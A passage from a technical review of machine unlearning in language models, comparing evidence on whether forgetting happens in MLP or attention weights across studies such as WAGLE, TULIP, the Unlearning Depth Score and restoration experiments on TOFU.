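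The toy MLP with three neurons shows how plain gradient ascent and Adam differ. On its one input, the coefficients were 3, 1 and 0, and the model gave "900" a probability of 98%. The error at the output is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token, about (−0.020, 0.002, 0.018). Each value vector's gradient is this error times its neuron's coefficient. Plain gradient ascent therefore moves neuron 1's value vector three times as far as neuron 2's and leaves neuron 3's unchanged. Adam's first step also leaves neuron 3's unchanged, but it moves the other two equally far, although only neuron 1 holds "900". The size of a change therefore gives some indication of where the answer is stored under plain gradient ascent, but much less under Adam, at least at the start.

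The down projection and the O matrix both write directly into the residual stream, so at a given position and depth they receive nearly the same error. By the same formula, their gradients then differ mainly because their inputs differ. The down projection's input is the neurons' coefficients, and O's input is what the heads have collected from earlier positions.

Q and K can affect the loss only by changing the attention pattern, so the error has to pass back through the softmax to reach them. If a position receives a share $a$ of the attention, the derivative of that share with respect to the position's own score is $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25, about 0.13 when the share is 84%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The error that reaches V is scaled by $a$ itself. A head that attends almost entirely to one position therefore sends very little gradient to Q and K, and much more to V and O.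 This follows from the architecture and holds whether or not the head stores anything.

### The weights that WAGLE selects

Jia and colleagues' method, WAGLE, scores every weight before unlearning and then updates only the highest-scoring ones. The score of weight $i$ is proportional to

$$\theta_i\, g^f_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_i\, g^f_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight's value, $g^f_i$ and $g^r_i$ are its gradients on the forget and retain losses, and $\gamma$ is a constant that they set by task. The first term estimates how much the forget loss depends on the weight, and the second adjusts for the effect on retained data. They rank weights by the absolute value of the score.

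Jia and colleagues selected 80% of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on TOFU and plotted the share selected in each kind of matrix. The share was higher in the attention output (O) and value (V) matrices and the MLPs than in the query (Q) and key (K) matrices. Selecting the same proportion by weight magnitude gave a markedly different pattern. They take the results as support for editing MLP neurons, and also as a sign that important weights aren't confined to the MLPs' key-value memories.

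The plot shows the density of selected weights in each matrix, which already corrects for size. A random selection would choose about 80% of every matrix, so the size of the MLPs can't explain why WAGLE selects a larger share of their weights than of Q and K. This preference would also have little effect on the overall split between MLP and attention weights. If WAGLE chose only 60% of Q and K, for example, the remaining matrices would need an average density of 84% to reach 80% overall, and MLPs would make up about 70% of the selected weights instead of 67%.

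The result fits the idea that V and O carry content while Q and K only direct attention, so that changing a fact's content means changing V, O or the MLPs. It also fits the softmax argument, since the score is computed from raw gradients, which tend to be small for Q and K. For TOFU, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million. The score then probably reflects mainly the product of the two gradients, so a weight with a large gradient on both sets would rank high whatever it stores.

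In Jia and colleagues' experiments with NPO on TOFU, selecting weights with WAGLE improved utility more than forgetting. WAGLE scored 0.960 on their average measure of forgetting, compared with 0.955 for updating a random selection of weights and 0.958 for updating all of them. The corresponding utility scores were 0.619, 0.423 and 0.562. However, WAGLE did slightly worse than a random selection in Lee and colleagues' comparison, so even the utility benefit is uncertain.

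The density of selected weights also doesn't measure how much those weights change. WAGLE selects which weights can be updated, and the optimiser determines the size of each update. Under Adam, two selected weights with very different scores would move equally far at the first step.

### Changes by depth in task arithmetic

Cai and colleagues do measure changes, though for a different kind of unlearning. Task arithmetic removes knowledge by subtraction. It starts from a pretrained model $\theta_0$, trains a copy on the forget set alone to get $\theta_{\text{fgt}}$, and subtracts the difference, called the task vector, from the model that knows everything:

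$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - w \odot (\theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0)$$

The standard method sets $w$ to 1 for every weight. PerTA, from Cai and colleagues, sets it for each weight to $|g^f_i| / (|g^f_i| + |g^r_i|)$, so a weight that matters much more for the forget set than for the retain set gets nearly the full subtraction, and one that matters mostly for retained knowledge gets almost none. The subtraction reverses the changes fine-tuning would have made, so it is split between modules in the same way as the changes from learning the facts.

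For Llama-3.2 1B and the 1% split of TOFU, Cai and colleagues plotted the task vector for Q, K and V in two early, two middle and two final layers out of 16. The changes grew steadily from the early layers to the last. This trend would not appear if every weight moved equally, since Q is the same size in every block. If they trained with Adam, one explanation is that deeper attention weights had steadier gradients over the run.

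The plots don't show O or the MLP matrices. In this model, Q, K and V contain about 10% of each block's weights, and the MLP contains 83%. We therefore can't infer from the trend with depth how the update divides between attention and MLP weights. If MLP changes grew even faster with depth, attention's share of the update would shrink even as its own changes grew.

The depth pattern also differs from WAGLE's, where early-to-middle layers looked most important for unlearning. The two results measure different things, and a weight that ranks high in a score computed before training can still move little. Cai and colleagues' weighting $w$ shows a third pattern, with more values near 0 or 1 in the first and last layers than in the middle. They suggest that surface features and meanings differ more between the forget and retain sets than grammar does.

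Cai and colleagues compute the weighting $w$ from the gradients of $\theta_0$, which was not trained on TOFU's fictitious authors and so can't have stored anything about them. Using $\theta_{\text{full}}$ instead gave about the same results on the 10% split, with a utility of 0.541 against 0.542. So gradients can identify useful weights without identifying where the facts are stored. They may instead show which weights the forget-set text would tend to change in any model of that design.

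Their ablations also show that the division of an update between modules needn't determine what the update does. Multiplying the whole task vector by 0.5 halves the change in every matrix and leaves the MLP share exactly as it was. On the 10% split of TOFU with Llama-3.2 1B, the results were:

| What they subtracted | Forget quality (log, 0 is best) | Utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
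|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task vector | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Half the task vector | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| Nothing (model trained without the forget set) | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

Forget quality here is the logarithm of the p-value from TOFU's test. Subtracting half as much brought the model much closer to one that never saw the forget set and preserved more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, with the same split between MLP and attention weights. PerTA can change the split because it weights each parameter separately. But it improved on halving by much less than halving improved on the full subtraction, and it preserved slightly less knowledge than halving did.

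### MLP growth under gradient ascent

Garg and colleagues directly compare MLP and attention modules. They ask why gradient difference so often severely damages a model when it is applied through LoRA adapters.

Garg and colleagues start their explanation from the error at the output, which shrinks in ordinary training as the model gets better. Under gradient ascent the error grows until the model puts all its probability on some wrong token, at which point the error has length $\sqrt{2}$. In the toy example, it would grow about fiftyfold, from 0.027 to 1.41, and stay there. They prove that if the loss rises without limit, then so do the scores that the network feeds into the final softmax. Those scores are the last layer's weights multiplied by its input, so if the input stays bounded, the weights have to grow without limit. If the input doesn't stay bounded, the gradient grows instead,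 because it is the error times the input. A second theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

However, these theorems cover only networks made up entirely of feed-forward layers. In a language model, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, which produces the final scores, rather than the MLPs inside the blocks. The proofs therefore don't show that a block's MLP should grow faster than its attention layer, and that claim rests on an experiment.

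One experiment applied gradient difference to Phi-1.5, a small language model, with rank-4 adapters on the 10% split of TOFU, and tracked MLP and attention norms for 1,000 steps. The MLP norms rose to 280 times their starting value with standard LoRA and 245 times with FILA, which uses the forget set to initialize the adapters. Attention norms grew much less, though the gradient norm for attention weights still rose from 15 to 850, or nearly sixtyfold. Growth was greater in deeper layers, particularly in the MLPs.

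Size alone can't account for this gap, because dividing by the starting value removes the effect of a module's number of weights. The gap is therefore evidence of some other difference between the module types. Its bearing on how the update is divided is less clear, because Garg and colleagues describe the 280-fold increase as a growth in norms in one place and as a gradient explosion in another. If it is a gradient norm, Adam would cancel much of the increase, though not all, because its steps can exceed the learning rate for a while when gradients grow quickly. If it is a weight norm, it can't be the norm of the correction $AB^\top$, because that starts at zero in standard LoRA and the ratio would be undefined.

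The MLP adapters also grew enormously in runs that failed. In this setting, gradient difference with LoRA lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones only from 0.93 to 0.85 on the forget set, but from 0.92 to 0.45 on the retain set. FILA destroyed the model's utility. This growth is therefore a poor guide to where a successful method would make its changes. Losses with a natural stopping point, such as NPO, should produce less of it.

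To bound the MLP updates, Garg and colleagues replaced the MLP correction $AB^\top$ with $\sin(\omega AB^\top)$, where $\omega$ is a fixed frequency, which keeps every entry between $-1$ and $1$. They did not apply the sine to the attention adapters. MLP norms then stayed bounded, attention gradients grew almost as before, and the model passed TOFU's test while keeping its full utility of 0.52. Forget quality was 0.94 in their main comparison and averaged 0.72 over five runs, compared with about $10^{-15}$ for standard LoRA.

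That suggests that MLP growth caused much of the damage, and that the model could tolerate the remaining growth in attention. But besides setting a limit, the sine turns a low-rank correction into one of much higher rank, which gives training more freedom. Other bounded functions did considerably worse, with tanh reaching a forget quality of at most 0.34. Garg and colleagues also bounded only the MLP adapters, so their results don't show the effect of bounding attention instead.

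A cleaner measurement would take fairly little compute. It would fine-tune the full model without adapters, use a loss that doesn't diverge, and record the change per weight in each of the seven matrices at every depth. A control run would train the same model on unrelated text with the same optimiser and number of steps. Any pattern in both runs must come from the architecture or the optimiser, so only the difference between them could be related to the forgotten facts. Even a clear excess of change in one module type would not show that those changes cause the forgetting.

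## Which module's changes cause the forgetting

To find out which changes make a model forget, researchers undo some of them and check whether the knowledge returns. Parameter restoration puts original weights back into the unlearned model, while activation patching copies activations from the original model into the unlearned one. The study that later work builds on used both methods, and its conclusion depends on treating the two sets of results as comparable.

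### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Hong and colleagues asked why fine-tuning methods pass tests of a model's answers even though earlier work had found the knowledge still inside the model. They considered three possible explanations, which were changes to the MLP coefficients, the MLP value vectors, or the information that attention extracts.

They used LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, with ten concepts for each model from ConceptVectors, a benchmark of concepts that models know well. The LLaMA concepts included Harry Potter and Star Wars, and the OLMo concepts included diabetes and the Olympic Games. They ran gradient difference and DPO on passages about these concepts from Dolma, which is OLMo's pretraining data, and from RedPajama, an open replica of LLaMA's. So the models had learned this knowledge in pretraining, unlike the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors.

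In the unlearned models, they restored one thing at a time, over windows of five consecutive layers:

1. For the coefficients, they copied in the values that the original model computed.
2. For the MLP value vectors, they put back the original down-projection weights.
3. For attention, they copied in the outputs of the original model's attention layers.

They measured the effect with the Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS):

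$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}^{*\circ}}{\text{loss}^{*}}$$

Here $\text{loss}^{*}$ is the mean squared difference between the unlearned model's next-token scores (before the softmax) and the original model's, and $\text{loss}^{*\circ}$ is the same difference after the restoration. They averaged both over the next 30 tokens on ten questions per concept. A KRS of 1 means that the restored model gives the same scores as the original, and 0 means that the restoration did nothing. They report averages over the two unlearning methods:

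| What they restored | KRS |
|---|---|
| MLP value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together, at the peak | above 0.9 |

Restoring an attention output also changes the input to later MLPs, which then compute coefficients closer to the original ones. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, restoring one element while holding the other two at their unlearned values. Restoring attention outputs now reached only about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo. Restoring coefficients still reached 0.8 or more in the last three layers, and restoring value vectors still had very little effect.

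They concluded that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients of the last MLPs. This partly fits the account in which MLPs store facts and attention carries them, because the stored knowledge seems intact. But under that account attention should control access to the knowledge, and here the MLPs appear to have most of that control.

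Hong and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods (DPO, gradient difference, and NPO with and without a penalty for departing from the original outputs) for side effects, using word overlap to compare the models' answers before and after unlearning. Over the training epochs, answers to unrelated questions drifted away from the originals along with answers about the target concepts. They attribute this to the changed coefficients, which would affect every prompt, but they didn't test the connection.

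### What a restored activation can show

The value vectors that Hong and colleagues restored are weights, but the coefficients and attention outputs are activations, which also reflect edits to earlier blocks. Copying the original coefficients into the last MLP of LLaMA2-7B therefore removes the effects on those coefficients of any edits to the 31 earlier blocks.

The toy MLP with three neurons shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that unlearning leaves the MLP's weights alone and edits only an earlier attention layer, so that the vector reaching the MLP is $(-1, 0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0, 2)$. The coefficients change from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The final scores for "900", "412" and "unknown" change from (7, 1, 3) to (−1, 4, 1), and the probability of "900" falls from 98% to less than 1%. The restorations then give these results:

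| What is restored | Final scores | KRS | Probability of "900" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 4, 1) | 0 | 0.6% |
| MLP value vectors | (−1, 4, 1) | 0 | 0.6% |
| Coefficients | (5, 1, 2) | 0.94 | 94% |
| Attention output, with coefficients held at unlearned values | (1, 4, 2) | 0.40 | 4% |
| Attention output, with coefficients free to change | (7, 1, 3) | 1 | 98% |

The stricter test gives the same ranking that Hong and colleagues found, with coefficients first and value vectors last. But here the attention weights caused all of the forgetting. The stricter test makes attention look less important than it is, because it blocks the path through which the attention edit affects the answer.

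Their results could therefore come from edits to the last MLPs' up and gate projections, to attention, or to earlier MLPs. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports large gradients in the final layers, but updating only the last two layers led to poor unlearning, which gives some reason to doubt that the last layers are the source of the forgetting. The coefficients in those layers may mostly reflect changes that training made elsewhere.

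The result for value vectors is more direct, since it comes from restoring weights. Undoing the changes to value vectors in any five layers isn't enough to bring the knowledge back. But this could also happen if training had altered both a neuron's value vector and its key, because restoring the value vector does nothing while the coefficient stays at zero. Better evidence that the value vectors still work is that the unlearned ones produced nearly the original scores when given the original coefficients. However, the highest scores came from the last layers, while Meng and colleagues' tracing placed factual recall in the middle ones.

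KRS can also be high when restoring a module brings back no knowledge. If unlearning added 5 to the score of every token, the model's probabilities would stay the same, but the mean squared difference would rise from 0 to 25. Restoring the module that caused this shift would then give a high KRS. Reporting the probability of the correct answer alongside KRS would show whether this happened.

### Restoring weights of both module types

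A fair comparison would restore weights on both sides. Let $M$ be the MLP weights and $A$ the attention weights, with subscript $o$ for original and $u$ for unlearned. Researchers could build two hybrid models, one with the original MLPs and unlearned attention and the other the reverse. If $S$ is the average probability of the correct answers on the forget set, the share of the knowledge that each restoration brings back is

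$$R_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{S(M_o, A_u) - S(M_u, A_u)}{S(M_o, A_o) - S(M_u, A_u)}, \qquad R_{\text{attn}} = \frac{S(M_u, A_o) - S(M_u, A_u)}{S(M_o, A_o) - S(M_u, A_u)}$$

It would be simplest to freeze the embeddings, normalisation and unembedding matrix during unlearning, so that MLP and attention weights account for every change. The two shares need not add up to one:

| $R_{\text{MLP}}$ | $R_{\text{attn}}$ | What caused the forgetting |
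|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Changes to MLP weights |
| Low | High | Changes to attention weights |
| High | High | The two sets of changes together, so that undoing either one brings the answer back |
| Low | Low | Either set of changes, since each is enough to block the answer |

In the toy example, restoring the attention weights brings back "900" and restoring the MLP weights does nothing, so the test correctly identifies the cause. The same test could check Hong and colleagues' claim about the last layers. Restoring only the up and gate projections of the last three blocks should bring the knowledge back if training changed the coefficients there directly, but should have little effect if the cause is upstream.

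Hybrid models can also fail because their modules are mismatched. Training adapts attention and MLP layers to each other, so original MLPs may work badly on the output of altered attention layers even though they still store the fact. A high share is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Accuracy on retained questions would help detect hybrids that are generally impaired.

A further problem is size, since restoring the MLPs of LLaMA-2-7B undoes changes to twice as many weights as restoring its attention layers. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) raises the same issue for freezing in ordinary fine-tuning. When models were trained on KoAlpaca, an instruction-tuning dataset, freezing attention removed 42.7% of the forgetting in a model with 410 million parameters and 30.2% in one with 1.4 billion. Because the comparison wasn't matched for the number of parameters, the paper does not conclude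 that attention contributes independently to the forgetting. A restoration experiment could control for size by also restoring a random subset of MLP weights as large as the attention layers.

None of this requires training beyond the unlearning run. Hong and colleagues restored the weights of only one of the seven matrices in a LLaMA block, so their results can't show how much of the forgetting comes from changes to the MLP or to attention.

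### Hybrid models in related experiments

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, built one of these two hybrids. Their models had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP and learned to predict the next bit in random sequences of 100 bits. Random bits have no structure, so a model can only predict them correctly by memorising them. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 steps, and by then the models had forgotten the first set.

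They then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set of sequences with above-chance accuracy. The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about those sequences, and the attention weights still produced input that the old MLPs could use after 40,000 steps on other data.

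Another of their experiments helps explain why. Simple classifiers could identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences a model was reading from its attention outputs with more than 80% accuracy, but accuracy stayed well below 50% when they used its MLP outputs. Attention seems to have learned a general way to identify sequences, including new ones, while the MLPs learned what came next in particular sequences. This weight-based evidence is the clearest support so far for the storage-and-transport account.

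But it is limited evidence about unlearning, for two reasons. The models forgot because they were learning new sequences, and new memories may overwrite old ones in the MLP. Unlearning has no new facts to store and may just block access to the old ones, which is easier. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report the reverse hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights. If that hybrid had also recovered some of the first set, the case for storage in MLPs alone would be weaker.

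*Where Identity Lives* reports both hybrids, but for learning, not forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of particular people, then copied either the fine-tuned MLP weights or the fine-tuned attention weights into the model from before fine-tuning. Copying the MLP weights alone raised the log-probability of the correct answers by about 80% as much as copying both, and copying the attention weights alone raised it by 58% as much.

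These shares add up to well over 100%, so the two module types hold partly overlapping information. The 58% gain doesn't fit a strict account in which attention only transports information, because the earlier model's MLPs had never learned about these people and held nothing for the new attention weights to transport. However, some of the gain may not come from knowledge of these people, since a model can raise the log-probability of the right answers simply by learning what kind of answer the questions expect, such as the name of a city. Measuring accuracy on questions with equally plausible wrong answers would separate the two effects. The same caution applies to the MLP result, which is also helped by MLPs usually having more weights.

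If unlearning reversed this kind of learning, restoring either the MLPs or attention would bring back a good part of the knowledge, and a method that edited only the MLPs could leave a substantial share of it in attention.

### Forming an answer and reading it out

The results above are weak evidence about depth, because late activations from the original model may already contain the answer. In that case, even a model that never learned the fact could produce it from them. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on Llama-3.1-8B in *TULIP*.

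They fine-tuned one model on all of TOFU and another on only the retained authors. For each answer token in the 5% forget split, they ran the retain-only model on the question and the preceding part of the answer. At one layer, they replaced its hidden state at the final position with the full model's, then let it finish the computation. The retain-only model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly on its own, since many are easy to guess from context, and all of them with the transferred state.

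Kim and colleagues describe this as two stages. In formation, the model encodes the answer token in the hidden state, and in readout, the remaining layers turn that state into output scores. They define the boundary for each token as the earliest layer from which the transfer succeeds at every later layer as well:

$$\ell^\star(x) = \min\left\{\ell : \tilde M_{k+1:L}\big(h_k(x)\big) \text{ gives the correct token for all } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

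where $h_k(x)$ is the full model's hidden state after layer $k$ and $\tilde M_{k+1:L}$ is the rest of the retain-only model. The need for success at all later layers excludes lucky hits. Success at the very last layer is nearly guaranteed, because little remains but the unembedding matrix, so the interesting finding is that many tokens cross the boundary earlier. The boundary also varied widely from token to token.

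This changes how to read the high KRS for late coefficients, because a perfectly unlearned model, retrained without the forget set, could also give the original answers after receiving late activations from the original model. Kim and colleagues point out that most patching studies don't control for what the receiving model already knows, so a success can't show which model supplied the fact. The natural control for Hong and colleagues' experiment would be to patch the same coefficients into a model that never saw the concepts. If that model's KRS were also 0.8, the high score would give no information about what the unlearned model still knows. This control would be hard to build for Harry Potter, which appears throughout the pretraining data, but easy for TOFU. The comparison isn't exact, since Kim and colleagues transferred whole hidden states rather than coefficients.

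Their unlearning method, also called TULIP, uses the boundary to choose where to apply its loss. No retain-only model is available in practice, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state and checks which token ranks highest. At the estimated boundary, the forget loss makes the hidden state perpendicular to the answer token's unembedding vector. Only layers up to the boundary receive a gradient from this loss. On the 10% split of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP had a mean p-value of 0.72 on TOFU's test, against 0.04 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO.

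They also applied the losses of older methods at the same per-token boundaries, on the 5% split. Utility here is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained and general questions:

| Method | Utility: original form | Utility: loss at the boundary | Forget quality: original form | Forget quality: loss at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | $3.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
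| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

The three methods that normally train on the final output all regained nearly the utility of the retain-only model (0.943), though these are single runs. Their usual damage may come largely from changes to readout layers, which every prompt uses. That would fit Hong and colleagues' finding that the effect of unlearning appeared in the coefficients of the last MLPs, and that unrelated answers changed too.

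TULIP provides less evidence about module type, since we can't tell from the depth at which an answer forms whether MLPs or attention layers formed it. In the storage-and-transport account, the boundary would mark the depth at which the fact reaches the final position, and the model could store the fact many layers earlier, at another token.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Patching can also run in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original one. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this to score how far unlearning has changed a model's internal states. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) also needs a retain-only model and has two stages.

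In the first stage, they take the hidden states that the retain-only model computes just before each answer token and put them into the full model, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta^{S1}_l$ be the resulting drop in the log-probability of the answer at layer $l$. A large drop means that the full model's state at this layer holds something about the answer that the retain-only model lacks. In the second stage, they do the same with the unlearned model's states, which gives a drop $\Delta^{S2}_l$. The score for one example is

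$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{S1}_l \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{S2}_l / \Delta^{S1}_l,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{S1}_l}$$

where $K$ contains the layers with $\Delta^{S1}_l > 0.05$, and clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's states hurt the answer as much as those of a model that never saw the facts, the score is 1. If the full model can still answer from them, it is 0.

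The first stage addresses part of Kim and colleagues' objection. The receiving model knows the fact and may fill in what the patched state lacks, but it can do the same with the retain-only states, and the score counts only the drop that remains. As a check, Lee, Kim and Jo scored models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set. For a 1B model, the scores were 0.153 and 0.496. They also found that a threshold of 0.77 best separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it.

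One example shows why they patch states instead of reading them with the logit lens. They trained a model with DPO to prefer "I don't know", and tested whether it retained the fact that an author writes historical fiction. The logit lens suggested that about 80% of the knowledge was gone, but UDS was 0.209. At layer 13, patching in the retain-only states lowered the log-probability by 1.299, while patching in the unlearned states lowered it by only 0.299. Unlearning had changed the states so that the unembedding matrix could no longer decode the fact from them, but the full model's later layers still could.

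UDS varied a great deal between methods on TOFU, with these scores for the configuration of each method that did best on the authors' other measures:

| Method | UDS |
|---|---|
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| DPO with an invented alternative answer preferred (AltPO) | 0.816 |

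Most of these scores are below 0.77, so the models keep some recoverable knowledge, as Hong and colleagues argued. But the scores are far from zero, and a model's states can change well before the last layers, so the claim that fine-tuning only adjusts the final output seems too general. NPO's score rose by about 0.2 when Lee, Kim and Jo took UDS into account in choosing its learning rate. A single model can also show both kinds of forgetting. One trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts.

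UDS can't show which module type caused the change. Lee, Kim and Jo patched four locations within each layer and found that patching the layer's full output had the largest effect at every depth, by a margin that grew in later layers. They therefore patch this full output, to which both module types contribute.

The score also depends only on the positions where the model is about to produce an answer token. Suppose unlearning altered only the Q and K matrices of late attention heads, so that the final position stopped attending to the subject's tokens. The answer would never reach that position, and UDS could be close to 1 while the MLPs that act on the subject still held the fact. On the storage-and-transport account, unlearning would have blocked transport completely but removed nothing from storage. Patching the subject's tokens as well would help detect this.

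### Forgetting through a shared shift

The forgetting might be caused by one kind of change that runs through both MLP and attention weights, a possibility that comparing the two module types leaves out. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found such a case in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

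Palit and colleagues explain this with a small model that has two weight matrices and a normalisation step between them. The inputs for different facts share a common component, so when many new facts push the output the same way, training moves the hidden states of old facts in that direction too. The facts in group A keep their positions relative to one another but produce the wrong answers. When they removed only the part of the first matrix's update that acted on the common component, recall of group A returned almost entirely. Removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

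Some unlearning methods seem likely to produce a similar shift. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to every forget-set question pushes all those outputs the same way, and the low UDS for most of its answers is consistent with the facts being hidden rather than removed. If the MLP and attention weights both contribute to a shared shift, restoring either module type might recover little, which would look as if each set of changes blocked the answer independently. Subtracting the shared direction from both sets of updates would distinguish these two cases. If the answers came back, most of the unlearning update would have been irrelevant to the forgetting, whichever module contained it.

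## What happens when only MLP or only attention weights are trained

Module-restricted unlearning freezes part of the model, so any forgetting can be attributed to the weights that were trained. If MLPs store the facts and unlearning has to change what they store, training only the MLP weights should forget about as much as training everything, with less damage, and training only the attention weights should do worse. Only a few studies have compared the two under similar conditions. Most found that training the MLPs works better, but the advantage is smaller than their conclusions suggest, and part of it may come from the experimental setup.

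### Layers 0 to 5 of OLMo-7B

Agrawal and Huang first ran causal tracing on 125 questions about the SemEval task's invented people. Restoring hidden states in layers 0 to 5 recovered the correct answers, which they took to mean that the MLPs in these layers store the facts. But a hidden state contains the output of every earlier MLP and attention module, so the tracing can support only the choice of layers. The case for MLPs in particular came from earlier research.

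They then trained the model with a version of gradient difference in which the weight on the retain loss, $\alpha$, changes during training:

$$\alpha = 0.3 \cdot 6^{\Delta L} + 0.8$$

where $\Delta L$ is the rise in the retain loss since the start of training. They recompute $\alpha$ after each epoch and keep it between 1.2 and 2.8. It is 1.2 at the start, about 1.5 once the retain loss has risen by 0.5, and 2.6 after a rise of 1, so a run that damages retained knowledge comes under more pressure to protect it.

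They trained OLMo-7B with this loss for eight epochs in four versions. "Knowledge" below is the share of questions the model answers exactly right. The membership score is 1 minus the accuracy of the membership inference attack, and the final score is the competition's own. MMLU accuracy before unlearning was 0.509.

| Weights trained | Forget-set knowledge (lower is better) | Retain-set knowledge | MMLU | Membership score | Final score |
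|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types, all layers | 0 | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.197 | 0.392 |
| Both types, layers 0–5 | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.410 | 0.217 | 0.467 |
| MLP only, layers 0–5 | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.477 | 0.010 | 0.353 |
| Attention only, layers 0–5 | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.472 | 0.005 | 0.285 |

In Agrawal and Huang's experiments, training only the MLPs made the model forget much more than training only the attention weights. They conclude that MLP-only training is the most effective strategy, but another of their four runs, which trained both types of weights in the same layers, had a higher final score, left half as much forget-set knowledge and preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The MLP-only run was clearly better than this combined run only on MMLU, where the attention-only run did almost as well as the MLP-only run.

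The MLP-only run also lost more retained knowledge than the attention-only run. If the original model answered nearly every question in both sets correctly, which is likely because the organisers had trained it to memorise them, then MLP-only training removed about 71 points of the knowledge to be forgotten and 16 points of retained knowledge, a ratio of 4.4. The ratio is about 9 for attention alone and about 16 for both types together. Attention alone may have a better ratio than MLPs alone only because it forgot less, since damage often grows faster as forgetting goes on. That can't explain the ratio for both types together, because that run forgot the most.

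Both restricted runs look worse on the membership scores. A score of 0.010 means the attack was right 99% of the time. The MLP-only model had stopped answering most of the questions, but an attacker could still tell almost perfectly which texts had been in its training data. Training both types of weights reduced the attack's accuracy only to 78%.

The choice of layers may also have put attention at a disadvantage. In the three-step account of recall, attention heads extract the answer in later layers, while attention in the first few layers mostly assembles the subject's name. Someone trying to block retrieval would probably train the later heads, which Agrawal and Huang didn't try. Their comparison therefore tests whether attention weights near the apparent storage site are good targets, and the retrieval argument doesn't imply that they are.

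Each result comes from one run, and because $\alpha$ is adaptive, the runs may not have minimised the same loss. If the MLP-only run raised the retain loss more, it trained with a larger $\alpha$, which would have limited its forgetting. With a fixed $\alpha$, it might have forgotten more and lost even more retained knowledge.

### Deleting neurons

A year earlier, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had compared the two module types without any training. They tried to remove a skill, the ability to predict computer code, while preserving the ability to predict ordinary text from a large collection called the Pile. They scored each neuron $n$ by how much more active it was on one kind of text than on the other:

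$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

where $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$ and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For an MLP neuron, $z_n$ is its coefficient. A neuron that is busy on code and nearly silent on other text gets a high score. In each of 50 steps they deleted 2% of the neurons, starting with the highest scores, and then recalculated the scores, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part.

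Attention layers have no neurons in the usual sense, so Pochinkov and Schoots treated the entries of each head's vector just before the O matrix multiplies it as neurons. Deleting one of these entries sets a row of V and a column of O to zero and leaves Q and K unchanged.

They measured selectivity as the largest gap, at any of the 50 steps, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile:

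| Model | Dropout in training | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Deleting MLP neurons was more selective in three of the four models, with no real difference in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots describe the MLPs as marginally better in Pythia, although these figures put attention slightly ahead. When they counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the top ten, and ignored very common tokens, the MLPs were ahead by 38.7 to 37.4.

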